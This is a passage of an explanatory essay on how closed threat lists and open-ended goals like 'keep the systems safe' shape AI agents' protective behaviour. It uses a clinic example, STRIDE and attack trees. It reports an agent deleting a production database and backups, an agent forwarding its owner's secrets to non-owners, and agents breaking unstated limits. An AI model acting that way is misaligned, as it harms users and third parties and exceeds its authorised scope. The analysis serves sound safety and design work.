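# Enumerated threat lists and open-ended protective goals in instructions to AI agents

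## What a protective instruction tells an agent

A protective instruction is any text that tells an AI agent to guard something. It has two main forms. A closed threat list names what to guard and which types of threat to guard it against, and covers nothing else. An open-ended protective goal names a condition to maintain, such as "keep the system safe", and leaves the agent to work out the threats and the responses. Security engineers have long written threat lists, a practice they call threat modeling, but mostly for other engineers, who could ask what a line meant. An agent often acts on the text without supervision, so it has to fill in whatever the writer left out.

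"AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how an agent runs. A language model plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Besides the model, an agent has a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), a set of tools, and an environment (the files and systems it can reach). A protective instruction is part of the harness. It reaches the model as plain text, and no compiler rejects it if it is incomplete.

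### The clinic

Take a small clinic whose computers an agent looks after. The clinic has a patient database, an appointment calendar and backups that run every night. The agent can read the logs of all three, and it has tools to lock accounts, stop programs, cut network connections and message the staff. The practice manager might give it either of two texts. The closed one mentions ransomware, which is software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for them:

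> Protect the patient database and the backups against ransomware, stolen passwords and accidental deletion.

The open one is shorter:

> Keep the clinic's systems safe.

An asset is something whose loss, exposure or alteration matters to the person giving the instruction. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, defines the term more broadly in its glossary for the health sector, as anything that has value to an organization, including people and computing devices. The appointment calendar is an asset by either definition, though the closed text omits it. A threat is a way in which an asset could come to harm, through attack, accident or failure. The *Cyber Threat* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is about as broad, covering any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

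Suppose that one afternoon the clinic's scheduling software vendor uses its valid access to start copying appointment records in bulk. On another night, an administrator starts moving the clinic's data to a new server. The move is legitimate but unannounced, and it appears in the logs as large transfers and paused backups while the building is empty.

Neither text mentions either event. The supplier's copying may be a real leak, since appointment records reveal who sees which doctor and when. If so, it is an unlisted threat, meaning one that can harm something the manager cares about but matches no entry on the list. The migration looks more suspicious than the copying but is harmless. An agent that acts against everything unusual may well catch the supplier, but it will also wreck the migration.

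How the agent handles such events depends on what it watches for, what it may do, and when it has done enough. Its instruction settles all three, on purpose or by omission. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, similarly requires the user and agent to share an understanding, before work starts, of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. This agreed scope must also include a time limit, after which the agent stops.

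### What to watch for

The closed text works well here. It pairs two assets with three types of threat, so the agent has six things to look for, and the manager can check afterwards whether the agent looked for them.

The open text depends on two vague words. One is "systems", which has no clear boundary. The calendar may run on the supplier's machines, receptionists may book from their own phones, and after a migration the old server still holds a copy of everything. Someone who works at the clinic could say which of these count, but the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess about a boundary can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Nothing in its instruction restricted it to that environment. It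 deleted the company's production database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

The word "safe" doesn't specify which harm to prevent. Political scientists had the same difficulty with "national security". *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, which means little until someone adds whose security and which values. To compare policies, one must also state how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. "Keep the clinic's systems safe" specifies only whose security is meant, and only roughly. The right action depends on which values the instruction covers. If "safe" means that no record leaks, the agent should cut the supplier off, but if it means that patients can book and see a doctor, cutting the supplier off may itself be the harm, because the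 calendar goes down with the connection.

Baldwin warns that security against threats to everything one values is almost a synonym for welfare and hardly helps anyone choose between goals. But a broad goal is still useful for threats nobody anticipated. Winstead, Chan and Willett's *System Security* describes the engineer's task as securing intended behavior despite both anticipated and unanticipated adversity. The word "safe" at least does not exclude unanticipated threats, which a list of anticipated ones cannot cover.

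### What the agent may do

Response authority is the set of actions an agent may take without asking when it believes there is a threat. It differs from capability, which is what the agent is able to do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes this distinction with cars: every autonomous car needs the capability to drive safely, and a police car also has the authority to stop other vehicles.

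Neither clinic text specifies which responses the agent is authorized to make. On noticing the supplier's copying, the agent could write to the manager, lock the supplier's account or take the whole calendar offline without breaking either instruction. The omission is easier to miss in the closed text because the rest of it is so exact. Naming the asset does not narrow the response either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, includes the example "clean up my Gmail", which names the asset but could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing.

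The manager could fill this gap with settings outside the instruction. Anthropic lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. The clinic's agent might then be free to read any log but need approval to lock an account, regardless of its instruction.

Asking is one form of escalation, which means passing a case to a person instead of acting on it. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when to escalate, models choose among acting, asking for authorization, requesting information and refusing. Asking for authorization and requesting information both count as escalation, but they call for different messages. An agent might request information by writing "Does the supplier's contract allow this export?" and ask for authorization by writing "May I lock the supplier's account?" *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the term "authority gap" when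 permission is missing because an agent is about to bind the user to something, or to alter something important, without a clear go-ahead for that particular step. For example, an agent might be about to halt a server migration halfway through.

Developers want agents to work through some gaps in their instructions without stopping. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in details while controlling side effects, and the *Model Spec* itself calls for caution about irreversible harm when the user's goals are unclear. How well agents manage this depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 practical computer tasks and blurred or removed one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context or the constraints. Five models, each in four harnesses, made 20,160 runs. With everything stated, agents completed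 the task in 77.0% of runs and followed the rules in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%. When the constraints were missing, completion held at 77.5% but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run was both complete and compliant.

The 4.7% measures how often agents guessed a limit they hadn't been told, in tasks designed to put restricted tools within easy reach, so it isn't evidence of disobedience. A missing limit tends to be harder to notice than a missing goal, because the work looks finished rather than stalled. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. A manager who forgets to state response authority therefore can't count on the agent to ask about it.

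### When it has done enough

An agent told to "keep" something safe or to "protect" it never finishes the task. Sifakis calls such aims invariant goals, which the agent must respect continuously, and gives safety as the classic example. Parking a car, by contrast, is a goal the agent can complete before moving on. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls invariant goals maintenance goals and illustrates them with a thermostat. A thermostat has an interval of acceptable temperatures and can leave the heating alone while the room stays within it, but "safe" has no such interval. Baldwin points out that absolute security is unattainable, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and the open text leaves that decision to the agent. The closed text partly settles it, because the agent can stop until the next check once it has checked both assets for all three threats, but the agent must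 still decide how often to check.

The word "keep" is also ambiguous, because it can mean repairing harm after it happens or preventing it. The clinic's agent could repair the loss of deleted records by restoring them from last night's backup, but to prevent the loss it might take away the staff's permission to delete records, and the same reasoning could lead it to take more and more control.

When OpenAI's timer runs out, the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. That suits booking a trip better than ongoing protection. If the clinic's timer runs out on a Friday evening, nobody watches the backups until Monday.

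### Listing some parts and leaving others open

A writer can separately choose whether to list the assets, the threats and the responses or leave them open. All eight combinations make sensible instructions.

| Assets | Threats | Responses | Wording for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Listed | Listed | Protect the patient database and the backups against ransomware, stolen passwords and accidental deletion. You may lock accounts; ask before anything else. |
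| Listed | Listed | Open | Protect the patient database and the backups against ransomware, stolen passwords and accidental deletion. |
| Listed | Open | Listed | Keep the patient database and the backups safe. You may lock accounts; ask before anything else. |
| Listed | Open | Open | Keep the patient database and the backups safe. |
| Open | Listed | Listed | Protect everything the clinic runs against ransomware and stolen passwords. You may lock accounts; ask before anything else. |
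| Open | Listed | Open | Protect everything the clinic runs against ransomware and stolen passwords. |
| Open | Open | Listed | Keep the clinic's systems safe. You may lock accounts; ask before anything else. |
| Open | Open | Open | Keep the clinic's systems safe. |

The closed text does not cover the supplier's copying, because it does not list the calendar as an asset or misuse of valid access as a threat. Adding the calendar to the assets would not be enough to cover it, and neither would making the threats open-ended while leaving the assets unchanged. The permitted responses matter more for the migration. An agent that mistakes the migration for an attack can do less damage if it may only lock accounts, though locking the administrator out halfway through would still do real harm.

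Ji and colleagues tested the effect of varying such parts separately, changing only the wording of requests for 69 kinds of software-operations task. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how exactly it identified the object, and how far the consequences would reach, which gave 32 versions of each task. Among the runs in which an agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named object to 8.6% with the vaguest reference. Making the action less clear had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The reach of the consequences barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones.

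The agents also asked more questions as the object grew vaguer, but their questions did not increase steadily as the intent grew vaguer. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that when the object is missing, the agent can ask an answerable question, such as which server is meant, but a vague intent gives it nothing definite to ask about. They tested mostly lightweight models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, on maintenance chores, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a stronger agent would behave when protecting the clinic. The difference between a vague object and a vague intent seems more likely to carry over. If it does, "Keep the clinic's systems safe" is likely to prompt few questions, because its intent is vague.

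"Listed" and "open" are also matters of degree. Baldwin notes that one can answer each of his questions broadly or narrowly, and the same is true at the clinic. "Medical records" is broader than "the patient database" but narrower than "the clinic's systems", and "malicious software" is broader than "ransomware" but narrower than any harm at all. The manager's two texts are at opposite ends of this range for assets and threats, but both are at the open end for responses.

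## How an agent works from a closed list, and how threats get past it

An agent with a closed list observes an event on the clinic's computers, checks it against the entries, and then either responds or moves on. It spends most of its effort on the checking. Threats can get past the agent at each of these steps, and the cause is not always that the list is too short.

### From event to response

The agent can compare only what it observes with the list. Suppose somebody logs in to the patient database at two in the morning with a doctor's correct password. "Stolen passwords" is on the list, but the log looks the same whether the doctor or a thief is typing, so the agent has no grounds for a match. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents' own conduct, where a tool call can break an organization's rule even though nothing the agent has read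 contains the facts that make it a violation. The agent needs more information, such as the staff rota, and rewording the list won't provide it.

An event matches the clinic's list if it combines a listed asset with a listed threat. Traditional antivirus software does much of its matching by looking for fingerprints of known malicious files. A language model matches by resemblance instead, so it may detect an uncatalogued strain of ransomware but may also mistake harmless activity for ransomware. The administrator's unannounced migration is a likely false match because ransomware gangs often disable backups before they encrypt anything.

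If the event matches a threat on the list, the agent responds within its response authority. If it doesn't, the agent has no guidance, because the clinic's text lists only the threats the manager asked about and doesn't say how to handle others. The agent could ignore the event, report it, use its own judgment, or block it until somebody objects.

*PolicyBank* (2026) calls a written policy complete when it matches what the organization actually requires for every action in every situation. Following the text guarantees correct behavior only when the policy is complete. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a competent agent can justify more than one action where a policy is silent or contradictory. In one of its examples, agents disagreed about whether an airline's policy lets a passenger make a flight changeable by upgrading the cabin first. Human employees can resolve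 such gaps by asking a supervisor or using what they know about the company, but agents usually can't do either.

This default matters more than anything on the list for the clinic's two awkward events. For both, the table covers the case where the agent correctly finds no match.

| When nothing matches, the agent | Supplier copies appointment records | Administrator migrates the server |
|---|---|---|
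| ignores the event | The copying continues and nobody hears of it | The migration finishes |
| reports it | The manager decides, perhaps hours later | The manager gets a needless message |
| uses its own judgment | It may or may not stop the copying | It may or may not stop the migration |
| blocks it | The copying stops, and perhaps online booking too | The migration fails halfway |

Setting the default may take only one sentence. In a small pilot on question answering, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material cut that to zero. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 90% to 6%, but it also began to withhold answers on 7% of the covered parts. Answering questions is very different from guarding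 a clinic, but the pilot suggests that how a model behaves beyond its material depends heavily on whether anyone has told it what to do there. With the same list, the clinic's agent could behave very differently depending on whether the manager adds "Message me about anything else that looks wrong" or "Ignore everything else".

### Four ways past the list

**An unlisted asset.** The supplier's copying affects the calendar, which isn't a listed asset, and it matches none of the listed threats. If a thief had taken the supplier's password, the threat would match, but the calendar still wouldn't be a listed asset. An agent could reason that the copying does affect a listed asset, because the appointments contain names and birth dates from the patient database, but another agent could just as reasonably disagree.

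A threat can get past the list because its type isn't listed. For example, a receptionist might open a neighbor's test results out of curiosity. The patient database is on the list, but the receptionist has used a valid password and deleted nothing. Similarly, a burst pipe above the server room could destroy both listed assets without any ransomware, stolen password or deletion.

**A listed threat can take an unfamiliar form.** Criminals break in through a flaw in the database software, copy the records, and demand money not to publish them. The manager would probably call this ransomware. But if the agent takes ransomware to mean software that encrypts files, it finds no match, because the files are still readable.

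*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break several agents that had email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server. One agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, where the study team had planted messages containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. When someone other than the owner asked for the Social Security number, Jarvis refused. But it agreed to forward the whole message that contained the number, and it blacked nothing out.

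Jarvis had no closed threat list, and its refusal presumably came from the training of its underlying model, Kimi K2.5. Still, a narrow entry on a list fails in the same way. Jarvis refused a request that named the sensitive item but not one that included the item without naming it. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, and their cases can't be used to estimate how common they are. In a separate test, their agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. One agent handed over a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking.

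**Harm from several harmless steps.** On Monday the administrator saves space by keeping the clinic's old backups for two days instead of thirty. On Wednesday a technician pauses the nightly backup during a software update and forgets to restart it. By Friday the system has deleted the last backup, as the new setting requires. Each step is routine, so an agent that checks events against its list one at a time finds no threat.

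Jarvis also disclosed its owner's mail in steps. A researcher posing as a collaborator with an urgent deadline first asked for a list of recent emails, with senders and subject lines, then for their contents. When the researcher asked Jarvis to double-check, the list grew from six emails to eighteen conversations, including another one with a planted secret.

More entries would close some of these gaps. The backup failure is harder to list because it results from a combination of events. An agent could catch it by checking a state instead of an event, for instance by testing every morning whether the clinic can restore a backup from the past day.

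### Narrow and broad entries

The manager could also replace a narrow entry such as "ransomware", which names one cause of harm, with a broader one such as "any unauthorized loss of data", which covers the result whatever the cause. The broader entry covers the burst pipe and the expired backups, which nobody would have thought to list.

The wording still doesn't clearly cover the supplier's copying. The clinic still has every record afterward, so the agent must decide whether losing control of data counts as losing it. The agent must also decide whether the copying is unauthorized, since the supplier has permission to read the records but perhaps not to copy them all. Changing the wording to "any loss, exposure or alteration of data that the clinic has not approved" would settle the first question, but the agent would then need to know what the clinic has approved, and nobody told it about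 the migration.

Broad terms can be read in different ways, and the same model may not read them consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which a model could take to mean only physical harm or to include emotional and reputational harm, switching unpredictably between the two.

Broad entries also delay detection. An agent watching for ransomware knows to look for early signs, such as a program starting to rewrite thousands of files. The entry "loss of data" includes no early signs, and the loss may be complete by the time it is obvious. A sensible compromise is to name the result and add the known causes as examples. But a reader may treat the examples as the whole list, or read the general phrase more narrowly because of them, and lawyers have long argued about both problems.

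### How people and models read lists

Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming some items excludes the others, so the calendar's absence from the clinic's text would be read as deliberate. Under another maxim, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a general phrase attached to a list covers only things like the items on it. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, traces this second maxim to Roman law. A will left somebody wine "and all sweet things", and the jurist Labeo thought the sweet things included only drinks.

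The second maxim governs catch-all clauses, general phrases such as "and similar threats" at the end of a list. If the manager adds that phrase to "ransomware, stolen passwords and accidental deletion", the agent has to work out what the three have in common. Two are attacks and one is a mistake. All three happen inside computers, so the clause probably doesn't cover the burst pipe. It may or may not cover the supplier's copying. As with a stolen password, the wrong party ends up with the data, but nobody has stolen anything to get in. A catch-all clause gives the agent less guidance when the listed items are more varied.

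Ordinary readers follow these maxims only some of the time. In *Statutory Interpretation From The Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) asked about 4,500 Americans what short rules meant, presenting the rules to some as laws and to others as a company's rules for its employees. When a rule listed "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% thought it covered only alcoholic drinks if it was a law, and 62% if it was a company rule. In another scenario, a rule said that no one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats, and someone arrived with a pet rabbit. Only 52% thought the rule banned just dogs and cats if it was a law, and 36% if it was a company rule.

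Each percentage comes from about 65 people, because only each participant's first answer counted, and the 62% is too close to an even split to mean much. The rabbit result is more relevant to the clinic, because a manager's instruction is much more like a company rule than a law. Most people who read the company rule extended it to animals it didn't mention, presumably because they could guess its purpose. The word "include" doesn't reliably make a list open-ended either. Tobia and colleagues got mixed results on whether a definition that "shall include" four kinds of vehicle covers any others.

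Language models seem to interpret text much as people do, at least when reading is their only task. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, put 180 real court disputes over the meaning of a text to 2,373 lawyers, 4,533 other people and several leading models. The courts had chosen the majority's reading in about four out of five cases, and the models' predictions matched the majority about as often. In many of the disputes about *ejusdem generis*, the model agreed with most readers where the judge had not, which suggests it may read a catch-all clause more broadly than the maxim allows. The model didn't seem to be recalling the cases, since it usually couldn't name the one it had just read.

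*Prompting from the bench* (2025), however, cites findings that models' interpretations are highly sensitive to the wording of the question, and Martínez also found that prompt design made a real difference. None of these tests gave an agent a threat list and something to guard, so they can't show whether it would treat the calendar as outside its responsibility. At least one coding agent has treated its written specification as exhaustive.

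Chen tested the maxims on more than 1,500 English speakers and found evidence that both can change how people read an ambiguous text. In a study by He and colleagues, a panel of models judged 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The models agreed with each other more often after the team either rewrote the ambiguous rules or added instructions on how to interpret them. Models can still agree on a reading that the author never meant, but the manager knows which reading is right and can write it down: "These three threats only", or "These are examples; treat any other harm to patients' data the same way."

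### Who has to show that an event is covered

A named-peril insurance policy covers losses from the causes it lists, such as fire, theft and hail, while an all-risk policy covers any accidental loss except those it excludes. To claim under a named-peril policy, the policyholder must show that a listed peril caused the loss. Under an all-risk policy, the policyholder generally has to show only that an accidental loss occurred while the policy was in force, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. If nobody can establish the cause, the insurer usually has to pay under an all-risk policy but does not have to under a named-peril policy.

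A closed threat list works like a named-peril insurance policy. The agent acts only when something matches an entry on the list. The all-risk version for the clinic might read "Protect the clinic's data against everything except planned maintenance." The agent would then act unless the exclusion applied. It would probably stop the supplier, since bulk copying isn't maintenance. It might also stop the migration, because the administrator never announced it and the agent can't tell that anyone planned it. The exclusions are themselves a closed list with the same kinds of gap, but a gap there leads the agent to block harmless work rather than let a threat through.

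The comparison is limited because an insurer and a policyholder argue after the loss, with time to gather evidence and a court to settle the matter. The clinic's agent has to weigh both sides alone while the copying is still going on, so for the agent the burden of proof amounts to a rule about what to do when it can't tell which side is right.

Insurance also shows what happens when a policy doesn't mention a threat. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and marked each pair as covered, excluded, silent, or having no public position. "Silent" meant that the policy neither clearly covered nor excluded the threat, so a claim would depend on disputed wording. One such dispute is whether prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, counts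 as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". An agent with "stolen passwords" on its list faces much the same question when a thief gets in without a password. The study records insurers' public positions, which may differ from what they would pay.

Insurers have met this problem before. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, they faced claims for cyber damage under policies written without it in mind, and Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required property reinsurance contracts to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses by 2020. Leung and colleagues find that new AI exclusions are reducing the ambiguity by removing cover. The clinic's manager could likewise write that the calendar is not the agent's concern, which would make the instructions clear but leave the supplier free to go on copying.

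### What can happen to assets left off the list

An agent that works hard enough to protect the listed assets may take what it needs from the unlisted ones, leaving them worse off than if they were only unguarded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine raises a score that depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so the world can't have more of everything, and each attribute has a minimum. If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum.

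To prove this, suppose the machine has settled on its highest-scoring state, but some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly, which would free some of the shared resource, and use it to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would then rise, so the machine can't have been in its highest-scoring state.

Suppose the clinic's agent has 12 hours of effort a day to divide among the patient database, the backups and the calendar, and the value of protecting each asset is the square root of the hours spent on it. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the first hour spent on an asset does more good than the fifth. The agent's score counts only the two listed assets, but the clinic cares about all three.

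| Hours on database, backups, calendar | Agent's score | Value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

When the agent moves from an even split to the split with the highest score, its own result improves by 0.9 and the clinic loses 1.1. In the last row, a single hour on the calendar recovers about 0.8 of that loss.

The theorem doesn't by itself mean that the person ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with the omitted attributes at their minimum may not be bad. Two more conditions must hold for the loss to grow without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a very low minimum. In the table the minimum is zero hours, so the damage is limited to neglecting the omitted attributes. It could go further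 if the agent shut down the scheduling software to free disk space for backups, or cut the supplier's connection because somebody might steal the password for any outside login.

Early results can also mislead. In the paper's example of a content recommendation system, the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being, but score only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers score.

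A language model working from the manager's text may well stop once it has checked both assets, because it isn't a pure optimizer. Developers also train models to avoid side effects. The pressure would be stronger if somebody graded or trained the agent only on how well the listed assets fared.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. They concede that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. At the clinic, the instruction would be "Change nothing outside the database and the backups", which would keep the agent from damaging the calendar but would do nothing about the supplier.

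Alternatively, the person can revise the score at regular intervals so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of the revisions. With the hours split 6, 6 and 0, the next hour would do the most good if spent on the calendar, so the manager should add the calendar to the list. But the model assumes that the person can see the state of everything, including what the score leaves out. An agent that reports only on the database and the backups will give the manager no reason to think about the calendar.

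## How security engineers draw up threat lists

The manager wrote the clinic's closed text from memory. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues warn in *Threat Modeling*, a guide to the approach their group developed at Microsoft, that a list made this way contains only what its writers know and remember at the time. Security engineers try to do better by drawing up a threat model, which describes a system's assets, its possible attackers, what can go wrong and what the engineers are assuming. Some methods go through the system part by part, while others start from an attacker's goal or from the losses the owner can't accept. Engineers tend to find different threats depending on the method they use.

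### Four questions

Most modern threat modeling is organized around four questions. Adam Shostack, who led the design of Microsoft's threat modeling tool, worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014 and explains it in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

A team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a sketch. Shostack prefers this to "What are we building?", which suggests that the team must analyze the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The team then asks "What can go wrong?" The wording leaves out "threat" because technical people get caught up arguing about what counts as one. Next, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" Asking how to fix the problem would be too narrow, since the team may also accept a risk, transfer it to somebody else or redesign the feature. The last question,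 "Did we do a good job?", covers both effectiveness and efficiency.

With a sketch of the clinic's computers, the manager would probably have put the calendar on the list. Shostack adds that a team can also finish with a record of what it won't do and why. In his example, a company decides not to collect pictures of customers' IDs at signup, because it would then have to secure data it never uses again. The clinic's closed text includes no such decisions, so the agent can't tell whether the manager deliberately left the calendar out or never thought of it.

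### STRIDE

STRIDE is a way to answer "What can go wrong?" without relying on memory. Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* credits Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with creating it in 1999. The name is an acronym for six categories of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The definitions here follow Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), and the properties follow Hernan and colleagues.

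| Category | Meaning | Property it violates | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A thief logs in with a doctor's password |
| Tampering | Changing something without authority | Integrity | Somebody deletes an allergy from a patient's record |
| Repudiation | Plausibly denying an action | Non-repudiation | Staff share a login, so whoever canceled an appointment can deny it |
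| Information disclosure | Viewing something without authority | Confidentiality | The supplier copies the appointment records |
| Denial of service | Degrading a service | Availability | Ransomware makes the patient database unreadable |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining extra capabilities | Authorization | A receptionist's account acquires administrator rights |

To apply the categories, an engineer draws a data-flow diagram. It shows data stores, such as the calendar, processes, which are running programs such as the scheduling software, and the data flows that connect them. At the edges are interactors, the people and outside services that supply or use the data. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which separate the parts the engineer trusts from those the engineer doesn't. People trust each other for particular purposes. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a dentist, whom you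 may trust with your teeth but probably not with your spark plugs. The clinic likewise trusts the supplier to run the calendar, but not necessarily to keep a private copy of every appointment.

Drawing the diagram can expose a gap before anyone has named a threat. In the guide's worked example, a company collects accounting files from its sales staff and analyzes them in a database. The first diagram shows data going into the database but nobody reading it, because the customer never mentioned a reader. Hernan and colleagues advise engineers to make sure every data store has both a writer and a reader. At the clinic, a program writes the backups every night, but the manager might struggle to name anyone who has restored one.

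The engineer then checks each part against the categories that apply to it. Interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes to all six categories. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The supplier's route into the calendar therefore has seventeen threats: two for the supplier, three for its connection to the scheduling software, six for the software, three for the software's connection to the calendar and three for the calendar. If the calendar also holds the log of who looked at what, there is an eighteenth, because an attacker might flood the log to hide something, as Microsoft's *threat modeling again what does stride have to do with threat modeling* explains.

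Numbers like this are normal. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and adds that many or most of them aren't meaningful. For example, impersonating another caller doesn't matter if the program treats all callers alike. Someone who knows the system has to cross such entries out. But the long list does include the supplier's copying. An engineer who checks the calendar for information disclosure has to ask who could take the records, and Hernan and colleagues note that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access.

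The categories are very general, so Microsoft's engineers also used prepared questions to identify specific attacks. One question was whether a data flow had any defense against replayed messages. In the worked example, asking this revealed that a salesperson could submit the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The attack wasn't new, but it had not been included in the analysis until then.

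Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case, STRIDE turned up a design issue that the team might not have noticed until much later. They did not compare it with any other method. They concede that the field has no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, though researchers have since measured what share of threats people find with STRIDE. They also cannot prove that parts which are secure separately stay secure when combined, because combining systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The clinic lost its backups this way. Deleting backups after two days is reasonable if a new one arrives every night, but a technician had paused the nightly backups.

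### An attack tree

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts an attacker's goal at the root of a tree. The branches are ways to reach that goal, and the engineer breaks each one into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one branch of an OR node but every branch of an AND node. The engineer can then estimate what each step would cost the attacker. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

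Here is a small tree for the clinic, with invented prices:

- Copy the appointment records (any of these): $1,500
  - Log in as a receptionist (both steps): $1,500
    - Trick a receptionist into revealing a password: $300
    - Get onto the clinic's network: $1,200
  - Log in as the supplier (both steps): $2,800
    - Steal the supplier's password: $1,000
    - Intercept the supplier's one-time login code: $1,800
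  - Bribe one of the supplier's employees: $8,000

Suppose the clinic starts requiring one-time codes from receptionists too, which adds $1,800 to the cost of logging in as one. That route now costs $3,300, but the cost of the whole attack rises only to $2,800, because the attacker would switch to the supplier's login. The tree also omits a branch in which the supplier copies the records itself, which would cost almost nothing and which neither login code would make harder.

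Schneier accepts that people can always forget an attack. He recommends giving the attack tree to somebody else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, suggests asking of each node whether it could happen another way. He also advises marking an attack that the system already prevents instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that somebody considered it.

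A tree can represent combinations of events, which are hard to show in a plain list. Shostack notes that the root can be a bad state rather than an attacker's goal. If the root is "the clinic has no usable backup", the two-day limit and the paused backup become branches of an AND node. An agent working from this tree would have reason to watch the nightly backup closely once it saw the new limit.

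### Assumptions

Schneier also uses attack trees to list the assumptions a system's security depends on. For example, the security of PGP, an email encryption program, might depend on the assumption that nobody could bribe its programmers. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, formally includes such assumptions alongside threats. Its protection profiles set out the security requirements for a type of product, such as biometric readers.

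Common Criteria (2022) defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. Its examples of threat agents include hackers, users, computer processes and accidents, so "agent" here does not mean an AI agent. "Ransomware" on the clinic's list names only a kind of action, without the agent or the asset. An entry in the standard's format would be "the scheduling supplier copies the appointment records in bulk". The list could also include an entry for a burst pipe.

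The assumptions in a profile describe the building, people and connections around the product. One assumption might be that users won't write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators treat the assumptions as true and don't test them, although they may notice unrealistic ones. If an assumption is false, the product may not provide all of its protection. Common Criteria (2025), a set of corrections, notes that profiles typically assume administrators follow the product's security policies at all times.

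A reader can learn as much from the assumption that administrators are honest as from a listed threat. If the list had no entry for dishonest administrators, the reader couldn't tell whether its writers thought the threat impossible, left it to somebody else or forgot it. Because the writers stated that they relied on the administrators' honesty, a clinic that doubts its own administrator knows it needs another defense.

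Engineers can also find threats that nobody listed by checking assumptions, because many events could make an assumption false. The clinic might write down, "We keep thirty days of backups, and a new one completes every night." The administrator's new setting would contradict this on Monday, four days before the last backup disappeared, even though no threat on the list involves retention periods.

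The standard requires the writers to link every threat and assumption to at least one security objective, and to trace every objective back to a threat, an assumption or an organization's policy. Some objectives apply to the product and others to its surroundings. A clinic could use the same division to record which protections belong to the agent and which to the staff. Meeting every objective counts as solving the problem, but only as the writers defined it. The standard doesn't cover how they arrived at that definition, so the links can be complete even if the writers left out the calendar.

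### Starting from losses

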